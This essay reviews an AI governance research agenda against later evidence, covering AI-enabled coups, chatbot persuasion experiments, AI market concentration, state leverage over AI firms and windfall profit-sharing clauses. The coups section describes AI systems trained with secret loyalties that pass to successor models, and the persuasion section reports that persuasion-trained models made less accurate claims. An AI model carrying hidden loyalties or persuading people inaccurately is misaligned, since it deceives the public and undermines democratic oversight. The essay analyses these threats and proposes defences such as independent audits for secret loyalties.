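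*Syft 0.5* (2021) describes software for putting structured transparency into practice. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the idea to the governance of AI itself, where outsiders may need to check information that they aren't allowed to see. GovAI pursued Dafoe's suggestion about cryptography, but it appears to have published no comparable body of work on how governments use surveillance against their citizens, and left that question mostly to economists and political scientists.

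### Soldiers' consent and AI-enabled coups

Dafoe devotes one sentence to soldiers. A regime can fall within days if enough of them refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer face that risk.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (whom Dafoe had thanked in the agenda) developed this into a much fuller argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They examine how someone could take power, including in an established democracy, whereas Dafoe describes a dictator who already holds it. Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials who carry out orders and engineers who keep systems running. Any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI can do their work, a very small group may be enough to seize power.

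Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state orders military or government AI systems that obey him personally, instead of the law or the chain of command.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company trains a system to serve them while it appears to behave normally. If that system helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and one hidden change could spread through a country's government and armed forces.
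- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and use it before others can respond.

The second and third routes broaden the agenda's concern, because the person who seizes power could be the head of a company. In disputes between AI firms and governments over military and surveillance uses, a firm that can refuse a government's request is a check on that government, but it may also have a dangerous amount of power itself.

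The argument also helps explain how a dictatorship could become robust. Surveillance of the public does little to protect a ruler from his own generals, who have troops and know his habits. A ruler would have much less to fear from generals if his forces were mainly machines that obeyed him. It is unclear who would control the machines after his death. Control might pass to a chosen successor, or rivals might fight over it.

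AI systems could also be a stronger check on illegal orders than soldiers, who obey them out of fear, ambition or habit. A system trained to follow the law might refuse every time, and it could not be coerced by threats to relatives. The danger comes mainly from letting one person decide whom the systems obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that military AI follow the law, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several groups share control of the most capable systems.

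Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and one would require AI that can replace most of the people a government depends on. Dafoe's premise that soldiers can restrain a ruler has plenty of historical support. The claim that machines will remove this restraint is conjecture, but plausible, and governments can act on it before they automate their armed forces.

### Can AI change people's political views?

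Dafoe mentions "scalable and effective persuasion" without saying how effective it would have to be. Researchers have since measured its effect in controlled experiments.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Additional training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models persuaded people by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

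In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how conversations with chatbots affect support for candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a conversation with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that favored Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point effect was roughly four times that of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

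These effects are large by the standards of political campaigns, which usually change few minds. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and paid attention to what they read. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and most people who dislike a candidate don't want to discuss her with one. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a conversation once it has started, which is probably larger than the effect a campaign could have on the same number of voters.

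Spending on AI-generated political advertisements is weaker evidence of persuasion, because it measures the volume of advertising and not its effect. A campaign may use an AI-generated video in place of one it would have made with actors. To find out whether such ads change votes, researchers would have to show them to some voters and conventional ads to others, and compare the two groups.

None of this evidence comes from a dictatorship. People in the experiments could hear the other side afterwards, and rival candidates can use the same tools. A government that controls the news, the schools and the only available chatbots might have a much larger effect, or people might distrust whatever its chatbots tell them. AI can clearly persuade some people, but the idea that it could keep a whole population loyal is still conjecture.

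The small benefit of tailored arguments also weakens the link between profiling and persuasion, which Dafoe lists together. So far, a chatbot doesn't seem to need a detailed profile of someone to be persuasive. Profiles are probably more useful to a state for finding opponents than for changing their minds.

### Advisers and collective action

Dafoe's last section on forms of government considers how AI could strengthen citizens. A personal AI adviser could explain a proposed law or compare candidates at little cost, so people could take part in politics without spending hours on it. He thought this might require near-human-level AI and so would come relatively late. But ChatGPT was answering questions about politics four years later.

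The experiments on persuasion give some reason to expect benefits from such advisers, because people respond to information in a conversation. They also show a risk, since the same chatbot can inform or mislead, and its user often can't tell which. Conversations with an adviser would also reveal the user's political doubts, which a secret police force would want to know. Whether an adviser strengthens citizens therefore depends on who controls it and who can read the conversations.

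AI could also help people who agree with each other act together. In Dafoe's example, an American voter prefers a third-party candidate but doesn't want to waste her vote. She could promise to vote for the candidate if 40% of other voters agree to do the same. Suppose 45% of voters would make this promise. Without coordination, each of them may vote for a major party because they expect the others to. If a system collected their promises and told them that the condition was met, all 45% could switch at once. They would still have to trust the count and each other, since nobody can check how others voted in a secret ballot.

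Other tools might have mixed effects. Good translation could help people organize across language barriers. Filters could steer users away from unreliable news or towards news they already agree with. Trusted lie detectors could make politicians more honest, although Dafoe notes that politicians might instead learn to believe their own claims.

Some evidence suggests that communication technology can help citizens organize. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies from before chatbots in which social media supported protest movements in various countries. Their own findings from China show that a government can respond with technology too. The two sides may use very similar tools. Dafoe suggests that an organizer could search social media for people who support a neglected cause, and the police could run the same search to find them first.

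## Market concentration and state control of AI firms

Private firms build most of the chatbots, search tools and facial recognition systems that governments and their opponents can use against each other. A government's power over its citizens therefore depends partly on its power over those firms. Dafoe asks in section 5 of the agenda whether a few companies will dominate the world AI market, and how countries without such companies will respond. He asks in section 6.2 when a state would take control of AI research.

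### The case for a global oligopoly

Dafoe expects an oligopoly in AI, meaning a market with only a few sellers, partly because an AI service is expensive to develop and cheap to supply. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion a year on developing its models and $20 a year on serving each customer. With a billion customers, it breaks even at a price of $30 a year. A rival with the same costs but only 100 million customers has to charge $120 to break even.

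Development costs also limit how many firms can survive. If customers together pay *M* a year more than it costs to serve them, and each firm has to spend *F* a year on development, at most *M*/*F* firms can break even. If *M* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, the limit is six firms. If *F* doubles and *M* stays the same, the limit falls to three.

Two other forces could help the leaders stay ahead. Better AI attracts customers, who supply data, which the firm uses to improve its AI. Skilled people and firms also gather in places such as Silicon Valley, so a country may pay to train researchers who then leave. Dafoe wondered whether Canada could keep the returns on its investment in AI, but noted that Google's lab DeepMind had recently opened two offices there. He thought AI was already producing something close to natural monopolies, with effectively one search engine (Google), one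 social network (Facebook) and one online marketplace (Amazon).

### The market in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered the strongest public models at the end of 2026. That fits the argument about development costs, since very few firms can afford to compete at this level. But a market with three close rivals is much less concentrated than Dafoe's examples, which have single winners.

Prices fit the argument less well. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index of model ability, Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and Meta's Muse Ember at 36. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder. Customers who can manage with a weaker model therefore pay very little, but those who need the best have only a few sellers to choose from.

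Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. The best come from China and are only months behind the leaders. Suppose a leading model costs $10 billion to develop and earns an extra $2 billion a month until a free rival catches up. A six-month lead would bring in $12 billion, enough to cover the cost, but a four-month lead would bring in only $8 billion. A short lag can thus make it hard for the leaders to recover the high development costs that were supposed to protect them.

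The loop from customers to data also looks weaker than Dafoe expected. Far more people use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini than Anthropic's Claude, yet Claude models are among the best. Developers can train models on public text and on problems whose answers a computer can check, neither of which requires many customers. The loop probably matters more in web search. In September 2025 the judge in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors.

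The claim about clustering has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and Google's headquarters are nearby, although it runs much of its AI research from London. China has a second cluster, which developed in a market closed to Google and Facebook.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, and that regulators should stop a dominant developer from extending its power to the businesses that build on its models. No developer has a monopoly so far, and the market of 2026 is better described as an oligopoly at the top with strong competition just below it. It is unclear whether the leading developers will capture most of the value. Some of it goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the specialized chips they all need.

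### AI nationalism and securitization

Dafoe writes that in 2018 countries without an AI industry worried about missing out on the most rewarding part of the world economy. Some people in the United States and Europe worried that China was using access to its market to extract technology from Western firms. Both worries could lead to AI nationalism, in which a state spends heavily on keeping AI skills at home and supports its own "national champions". In *AI Nationalism*, the essay Dafoe cites for the term, the technology investor Hogarth predicted an arms race between states that might speed up AI development. He stressed that he was not recommending this, and hoped that countries would later cooperate and treat AI as a global public good.

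Strategic trade theory explains why a subsidy can benefit a country when a market has room for few firms. In a standard example, a firm alone in the market earns 100, but if an American and a European firm both enter, each loses 5. The American firm is there first, so the European firm stays out. Europe then offers its firm 10 for entering. The European firm now gains at least 5 whatever its rival does, so it enters, and the American firm leaves to avoid a loss. Europe has spent 10 and its firm has 110, a net gain of 100. But if the United States pays the same subsidy, both firms stay and each country loses 5.

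Securitization means treating AI research and development as a matter of national security. Most basic AI research was open in 2018, because researchers wanted recognition and believed in sharing results. Dafoe thought this could change if governments came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a military or economic asset. He also thought secrecy could be safer if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, because it would keep the leader's capabilities from spreading.

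AI nationalism and securitization can conflict. AI nationalism favors a national champion that sells its products around the world, while securitization may require the same firm to stop selling to a rival power or publishing its results.

Dafoe writes that once AI gives a strategic military benefit, the logic of international security will "likely dominate, or at least heavily shape" economic decisions. If security dominates, governments will accept substantial economic losses to gain it and will not give it up for money. The weaker claim, that security will heavily shape these decisions, is almost impossible to disprove, since every government considers security to some extent.

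### Which technologies are strategic?

A government that wants to protect strategic technologies first has to identify them. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a rough formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. *Externality* is how much it affects others in ways that a firm or a single branch of the military won't take into account. *Nationalization* is how far those effects favor one country over its rivals, and does not refer here to state ownership.

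An asset's strategic level is the product of its importance, externality and nationalization, so it needs all three. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1, with invented numbers. Basic medical research might score 0.9 on importance and 0.8 on externality, but only 0.1 on nationalization because its results spread to every country, which gives it a strategic level of about 0.07. A fiber for rockets might score only 0.3 on importance, but 0.9 and 0.8 on the other two if a single vulnerable factory makes it. Its level would be about 0.22, three times as high.

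Ding and Dafoe distinguish three reasons why firms and military services acting alone may do too little:

| Logic | The problem | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Early entrants build up advantages that newcomers can't match without state support | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Benefits spread through the whole economy, so the firm that pays collects only some of them | American railroads, 1850–1890 |
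| Dependency | An adversary could cut off a supply that has few substitutes | Nitrates for German explosives, 1914–1918 |

American mistakes during the technology rivalry with Japan illustrate the framework. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many standard tools were available from several countries, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that would have made the United States less dependent on Japan. The government would have done better to concentrate on the few specialized tools that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics.

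The opposite mistake came to light in 1988, when the American clothing company Avtex announced that it was closing. Military planners had asked which technologies were important, but not which supplies could suddenly stop. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fiber that American missiles and rockets needed, and finding a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last, so officials eventually made a deal to keep the company open.

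Such mistakes are easier to see in hindsight, and Ding and Dafoe don't claim that their cases prove the theory. They concede that Japan's later economic troubles removed the long-term danger in machine tools anyway. The formula also has no agreed units, so two officials could give the same technology very different scores. It is most useful as a checklist to keep people from treating everything that is important as strategic.

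Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI, but think the infrastructure logic is the most central. AI could improve many industries, though if it follows the pattern of earlier general purpose technologies, this will take decades and many complementary inventions. On this view, a government gains a good deal by helping ordinary businesses use AI, in addition to protecting the few firms that develop it. The dependency logic applies more clearly to chips, which they list as having been a dependency problem since 1980.

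### Who controlled earlier technologies

Jade Leung, another GovAI researcher, asked how control over a technology changes as it matures. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, follows three groups (the state, firms and researchers) through three phases:

1. **Emergence and promise.** Researchers make the first breakthroughs, mostly with government money.
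2. **Commercialization and proliferation.** Firms take over most of the funding and innovation, and the technology spreads abroad.
3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few firms dominate, and a shock such as an attack or a new foreign rival leads the state to try to regain control.

She tested this model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She chose them from seven candidates because they scored highest overall on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use.

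| | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Military, then university research |
| Is the state an essential customer? | Yes | No | No |
| Reason for tighter control | China's rise in space | The 2001 anthrax attacks and risky experiments | Foreign espionage, cyberattacks and the loss of access to communications |
| Main controls | Limits on satellite exports | Rules for foreign researchers, and limits on funding and exports | Export limits, and pressure on researchers and firms |

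In all three cases, funding moved from the state to firms and the government used export controls, but its success varied widely. Aerospace firms depended on government contracts, so they had little choice but to accept the government's rules. Cryptography firms had other customers, and in the 1990s they won looser export controls.

Cryptography is also the best precedent for control of research. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, once had a near monopoly on cryptographic research. When university researchers made their own discoveries in the 1970s, the agency pressed some of them to withdraw papers, restricted grants and set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers before publication. Many researchers complied, but the agency soon accepted that it could not contain the research and turned to commercial products. Some firms cooperated secretly.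 Leung cites a report that the NSA made a $10 million deal with the security company RSA, under which a weak random number generator became the default in RSA's products.

Three cases from one country are limited evidence for a general pattern. Leung also revised the model while studying the cases, which partly explains why it fits them well. Her ideas about public opinion fit the cases least well. She expected firms to face a backlash for selling technology to the state, but found a clear one only in cryptography.

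AI is a fairer test because she made her predictions in advance. She expected the state to use export controls on AI, with limited success against software. As she predicted, the United States turned to export controls, introducing broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Chinese open-weight models lag only slightly, which suggests that she was also right about the limits of such controls.

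Leung also expected researchers to lose influence. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI weapons. Leung thought Google's response might be an exception, because Amazon and Microsoft had kept government contracts despite similar protests. Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025.

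Third, she predicted that AI firms would split into those willing to work with the military and those that refused. She thought well-known companies would refuse more often because they have more to fear from public opinion. This prediction has been less accurate, since the leading developers now all seek government work and argue mainly about the terms.

### Antitrust and other legal tools

Governments could also break up the firms in an AI oligopoly, unless they come to depend on those firms for defense. O'Keefe (2020), in *How will national security considerations affect antitrust decisions in AI?*, compared twelve American cases from the previous century in which national security influenced antitrust enforcement. He was a GovAI affiliate and an employee of OpenAI, which had a stake in the answer.

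O'Keefe found that security arguments have come up repeatedly in antitrust cases, but that the government has rarely used those cases to pursue unrelated security goals. Where security and economic considerations conflicted, economic considerations gained weight over time, and the president often had to settle the conflict. The cases against the telephone company AT&T fit this trend. In 1956 AT&T kept its manufacturing arm after the Defense Department argued for leaving the company intact. In 1981 the Defense Department again objected to a breakup, but the Justice Department continued its case, and AT&T agreed to split up in 1982.

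Lawyers still disagree about how much weight competition law should give to security. The OECD treats security as one of the facts that can affect competition in a market, not as a separate aim of competition law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* agrees that antitrust law is the wrong tool for security policy, but warns that a remedy imposed on an AI lab could accidentally disrupt systems or oversight that matter for security. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute rejects the idea that security requires protecting large technology companies. It argues that less competition reduces innovation and leaves the government dependent on a few contractors.

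Companies expect arguments about national strength to help them. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* advises technology firms to present their decisions as good for innovation, jobs and American competitiveness. Google used a similar argument against a breakup in the search case. Consistent with O'Keefe's pattern, the Justice Department asked for the sale of Google's Chrome browser anyway, and the judge refused mainly on economic grounds, including new competition from AI chatbots.

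Antitrust is only one of the government's options. In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung and colleagues at GovAI reviewed ten tools available under existing American law and ranked them by how likely the government was to use them on AI for security reasons:

1. Research spending
2. Limits on foreign investment
3. Export controls
4. Vetting of visa applicants
5. Easier visas for skilled people
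6. Secrecy orders on inventions
7. Voluntary screening of publications
8. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry
9. Antitrust enforcement
10. The doctrine that some knowledge is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, which the government has applied to nuclear weapons

The top of the ranking has held up well, given how important export controls have been since 2022. But the list leaves out buying part of a company and declaring a domestic AI firm a risk to the military's supply chain, both of which the US government has since done.

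### From subsidy to ownership

Recent American cases involve several kinds of influence, and they give the state different amounts of power.

| Instrument | What the state relies on | What a firm can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Money that the firm wants | Turn down the money |
| Ownership | The rights attached to its shares | Limit those rights before selling the shares |
| Procurement pressure | Its own contracts, and its influence over other customers | Sell to someone else, or sue |
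| Control of publication | Secrecy orders, or requests that carry an implied threat | Refuse a request, or challenge an order |

In August 2025, the US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for money it had promised as subsidies. According to Intel's announcement, the government received 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants for manufacturing in the United States, and $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military.

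The shares give the government little control, since it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories, the part of the company the government cares about. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the deal addresses a dependency, because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. It is also a clear case of AI nationalism, since the state now owns part of a national champion.

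### Nvidia's payment for export licenses

In August 2025 the government also made an arrangement with Nvidia that is none of the four. It had stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. It then began to license them, and officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%.

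This is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of Dafoe's claim. Paying 15% of the revenue to the US Treasury doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese military, so it doesn't make dangerous sales safe. If the sales were harmless, there would be no security reason to restrict them.

The administration also made a security argument that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help Chinese chipmakers improve theirs. Ding and Dafoe recognize the same trade-off, as export restrictions can slow a country's own innovation. This argument could justify the sales, but it doesn't explain the fee. The simplest reading is that the government was willing to bargain over a security control, even though it already regarded AI as important to military power.

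### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. He said officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. He pointed out that officials would be treating the company as a danger to national security in the first case and its model as essential in the second.

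The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department said it would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

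Losing a government contract is ordinary procurement pressure, which a firm with many private customers can survive. Leung's comparison of aerospace and cryptography would suggest that Anthropic could resist this pressure better than an aircraft manufacturer could. The supply chain label is more powerful because it also affects those private customers. A customer that works for the military may have to keep Claude out of that work, and may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

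OpenAI's quick agreement also helped the government. With three leading developers, the department could punish one and still buy from another, which would be much harder with only one. Competition among AI firms therefore keeps the government from depending on any one of them, but weakens a firm that wants to limit how the government uses its technology.

The dispute supports Dafoe on the dominance of security, because the government put control over military use ahead of the commercial success of a leading American firm. It contradicts him on AI nationalism, which suggests the government would protect such a firm. The department also risked losing one of the best available models, so the dispute was at least partly about who sets the rules rather than military strength.

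### The request to pause cryptography research

Control of publication came up again in December 2026, involving the NSA as it had in the 1970s. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small group in contact with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had discovered. They did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were working on safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

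This was reportedly a request, not an order, so it belongs with voluntary screening, seventh on the list in *AI Policy Levers*. Leung had predicted both legal limits on AI research and softer arrangements like this one. The companies' response also resembles that of the earlier researchers she described, who cooperated on some points without giving up their work.

There is a reasonable case for delaying publication. In a paper that GovAI lists among its work from 2019, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the debate over whether publishing AI research reduces misuse had borrowed its ideas from computer security. A software company can often repair a published flaw within days, but replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years, so publishing a flaw in it early could help attackers for much longer.

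Market concentration makes research easier to control. In the 1970s the NSA faced researchers at many universities, whereas today it can approach two companies that do much of the most advanced work. Dafoe covers markets and security in separate sections and doesn't make this connection. The NSA may not keep this advantage for long. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, others will soon be able to look for the same weaknesses, and the NSA can't ask all of them to stop.

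## Commitments to share the profits of advanced AI

A government that taxes an AI firm or buys part of it will probably spend most of the money on its own citizens. In the agenda's pages on ideal governance, Dafoe raises the possibility that people could instead commit now to sharing wealth that nobody has yet. He gives three reasons: people care less about distant gains and losses, an extra dollar is worth less to someone already rich, and nobody knows yet who will own the wealth.

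### The case for promising early

Suppose two countries are equally likely to lead the world in AI. The leader will have wealth of 100 and the other country 4, and a country's welfare is the square root of its wealth. Without an agreement, each country's expected welfare is 6, the average of 10 and 2. If they agree that the leader will give the other 20, their wealth will be 80 and 24, and each country's expected welfare rises to about 6.9. Both gain from the agreement, just as two homeowners can gain by insuring each other against fire.

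Discounting adds less to the case. At 10% a year, a promise to pay $100 in 20 years costs the giver only about $15 today, but if the recipient discounts at the same rate, it is also worth only about $15 to her. Delay therefore lowers the promise's cost and its value equally, unless the benefits lose value more slowly than the giver's money does. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) say that some benefits do. For example, a lasting concentration of wealth and power would harm the long-term future about as much whether it began a little sooner or later.

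The insurance argument fits countries better than companies. A shareholder with stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to insure against one of them losing, since she probably owns part of the winner too. And if a firm promises to share its profits with everyone, most of the recipients have nothing to promise in return, so the firm is making a cheap gift and needs a reason other than insurance to make it.

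Countries also have to make the promise before it is obvious who will win. In the example, a country gains from the promise as long as its chance of leading is below about 73%. If it cared only about its average wealth, the limit would be 50%. Dafoe's argument therefore still holds when countries have some idea of who is ahead, but not when they are nearly certain.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each still believe that one of the others will win, so their owners have some reason to insure one another by agreeing to share profits. People in countries without a leading AI firm already know they are unlikely to own the winner, so they have little of the uncertainty that was supposed to make sharing easy.

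### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which a firm promises to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea, which O'Keefe and five GovAI colleagues, including Dafoe, then worked out in detail.

The trigger is the firm's yearly profit, before income tax, as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). A dollar amount that looks enormous today could be ordinary in a much richer world. O'Keefe and colleagues call profits a windfall when they exceed about 1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06%.

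They offer this schedule as an illustration and expect others to improve it:

| Part of the firm's profits, as a share of world product | Share of that part the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets. A firm with profits of 2% of world product gives nothing from the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9% and a fifth of the last 1%. In total it gives 0.209% of world product, about a tenth of its profits. Since each rate applies only to profits above a threshold, a firm always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second bracket let everyone test the system while little money is at stake. They could also help show a court, years later, that the firm meant the promise seriously.

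### The schedule applied to Nvidia

Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for one quarter in November 2026, according to Xinhua. Four such quarters would bring in $261.2 billion, or 0.22% of world product if that is roughly $120 trillion. Nvidia is only an illustration here, because it has not signed a windfall clause and four times one quarter is not a forecast.

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Donation |
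|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world product | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| The rest | $141.2 billion | 1% | $1.4 billion |

Nvidia would give away about half a percent of its profit. The exact figure for world product hardly matters, because a $10 trillion difference changes the donation by only $100 million. Using after-tax profit makes a bigger difference. If tax took a sixth of Nvidia's profit, its pre-tax profit would be about $313 billion and its donation about $1.9 billion.

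Nvidia would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year to reach the 20% bracket. Below that level, a company bound by the clause would give roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity, so the clause would do little to reduce any inequality that arises before profits grow that large.

The schedule also treats each firm separately, so it suits a market with one dominant firm. This is a serious weakness if AI remains an oligopoly, as it is in 2026. One firm with profits of 9% of world product would donate about 1.6% of world product. Ten firms with profits of 0.9% each would earn the same total but together donate only 0.08%, a twentieth as much.

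### Could a company legally make this promise?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm might sign such a commitment to win goodwill, attract staff and make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax its profits. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. AI researchers seem unlikely to accept wages that much lower in return for a distant promise.

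Company directors must also act in the company's interest. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts allow reasonable donations and use the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable. A windfall payment could exceed that amount. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but an investor had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier in 2005.

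Once a firm has signed, the organization distributing the money would have a contractual right to it. American courts have traditionally favored promises to charities, particularly when the charity has acted on them. Under Delaware law, shareholders would normally have about three years from signing to challenge the clause. After that, a court would hesitate to cancel an innocent recipient's rights.

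### The cost of waiting

The legal argument works only while a windfall is unlikely, and so does the economic one. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Under the schedule, it would then owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost of the promise in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, which is more usual, gives about $1.1 billion.)

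If the same firm had a 30% chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the promise would cost it about $510 billion by the same method. That is nearly 800 times as much, and more than any plausible gain in goodwill would be worth.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that firms become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and warn that "the clock is ticking". They answer the worry that signing would look like boasting by saying that signing is evidence that a firm does not expect a windfall soon. If so, the firms most willing to sign are those least likely to pay. One variation they suggest would ask less of firms with better prospects, which might persuade the leading firms to sign but would raise less money from them.

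### Who would receive the money?

They sketch three possible recipients:

- A **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund** would pay for the projects that its experts judge to do the most good for the money.
- A **Windfall Trust** would have every living person as an equal beneficiary.
- An **AI for Good Fund** would pay specialist teams to use AI for widely accepted goals, such as the UN's targets on poverty and health.

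Equal payments would be easy to understand but small. If $488 billion were divided among ten billion people, each would get about $49. That would help a very poor family but would not replace a lost salary. O'Keefe and colleagues cite charity research that finds some health programs, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective than cash, and they prefer to leave the choice between the two open.

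A recipient can also fail the people it is supposed to represent. After the Second World War, a Belgian mining company that had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb offered the Congo's colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. To guard against this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing managers from several countries and giving an outside party a contractual right to sue the fund if it neglects its purpose.

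### Agreements that can survive upheaval

A contract that depends on world product assumes that someone will still measure it, and that money will still mean roughly what it does now. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's 2019 GovAI report, considers how to write agreements when the drafters know little about the world in which those agreements will apply. The drafters may not know which of several outcomes will occur, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, as with a die that has an unknown number of sides. Or the outcome may be unfamiliar, like a country they have never visited.

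He proposes postponing some decisions until people know more, while limiting in advance how those decisions can be made. Lawyers already have several tools for this.

| Tool | How it deals with change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One party can accept a fixed offer later | The terms can't adapt |
| Impossibility doctrines | A court releases a party when events destroy a basic assumption of the contract | Courts rarely release a party just because the market has changed |
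| Contractual standards | The contract requires "best efforts", for example, without listing exact actions | Courts may refuse to enforce a vague standard |
| Renegotiation | Certain events oblige the parties to look for new terms | They may not agree on any |
| Third-party resolution | An expert or arbitrator makes a binding decision | Both sides have to trust the third party |

In one of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price. War closes the Suez Canal and makes the voyage 3,000 miles longer, but he still has to deliver at that price. In another, a builder is repairing a grain elevator when it burns down, and he has no further obligation. A huge AI profit is like the longer voyage. A windfall clause is written for that very event, so the firm could hardly claim that the profit excused it from paying. The end of reliable statistics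 on world product would be more like the fire, and so more likely to excuse the firm.

Courts may also refuse to enforce a vague promise. An American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because publishing has standards for judging such work. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use "their best efforts" to agree on a new contract. A promise to use AI profits "for the benefit of humanity" would probably be unenforceable too, unless the contract included a way to measure the benefit.

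Third-party resolution seems to be the most useful tool for a windfall clause. An independent panel could choose a new measure if world product no longer worked as one, or decide whether a new tax should replace the payments. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper, concede that taxation might be better overall, though a clause can send money abroad and needs no political majority.

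### Would firms pay?

A firm could try to move its profits to a subsidiary, but the clause can cover the whole group. It could also sell its AI to a company that has not signed, but the price would count as profit, so the firm would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the firm. The firm could not legally pay out the profits as dividends first, because the donation is a debt.

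These answers work better for assets than for people, because researchers could leave and build a similar system at a new company that hasn't made the commitment. A developer can also avoid making a profit by spending all its revenue on training the next model, and it then owes nothing however powerful it becomes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the obligation on the firm's market value instead, which is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but the firm might then have to pay in a year when it made no money.

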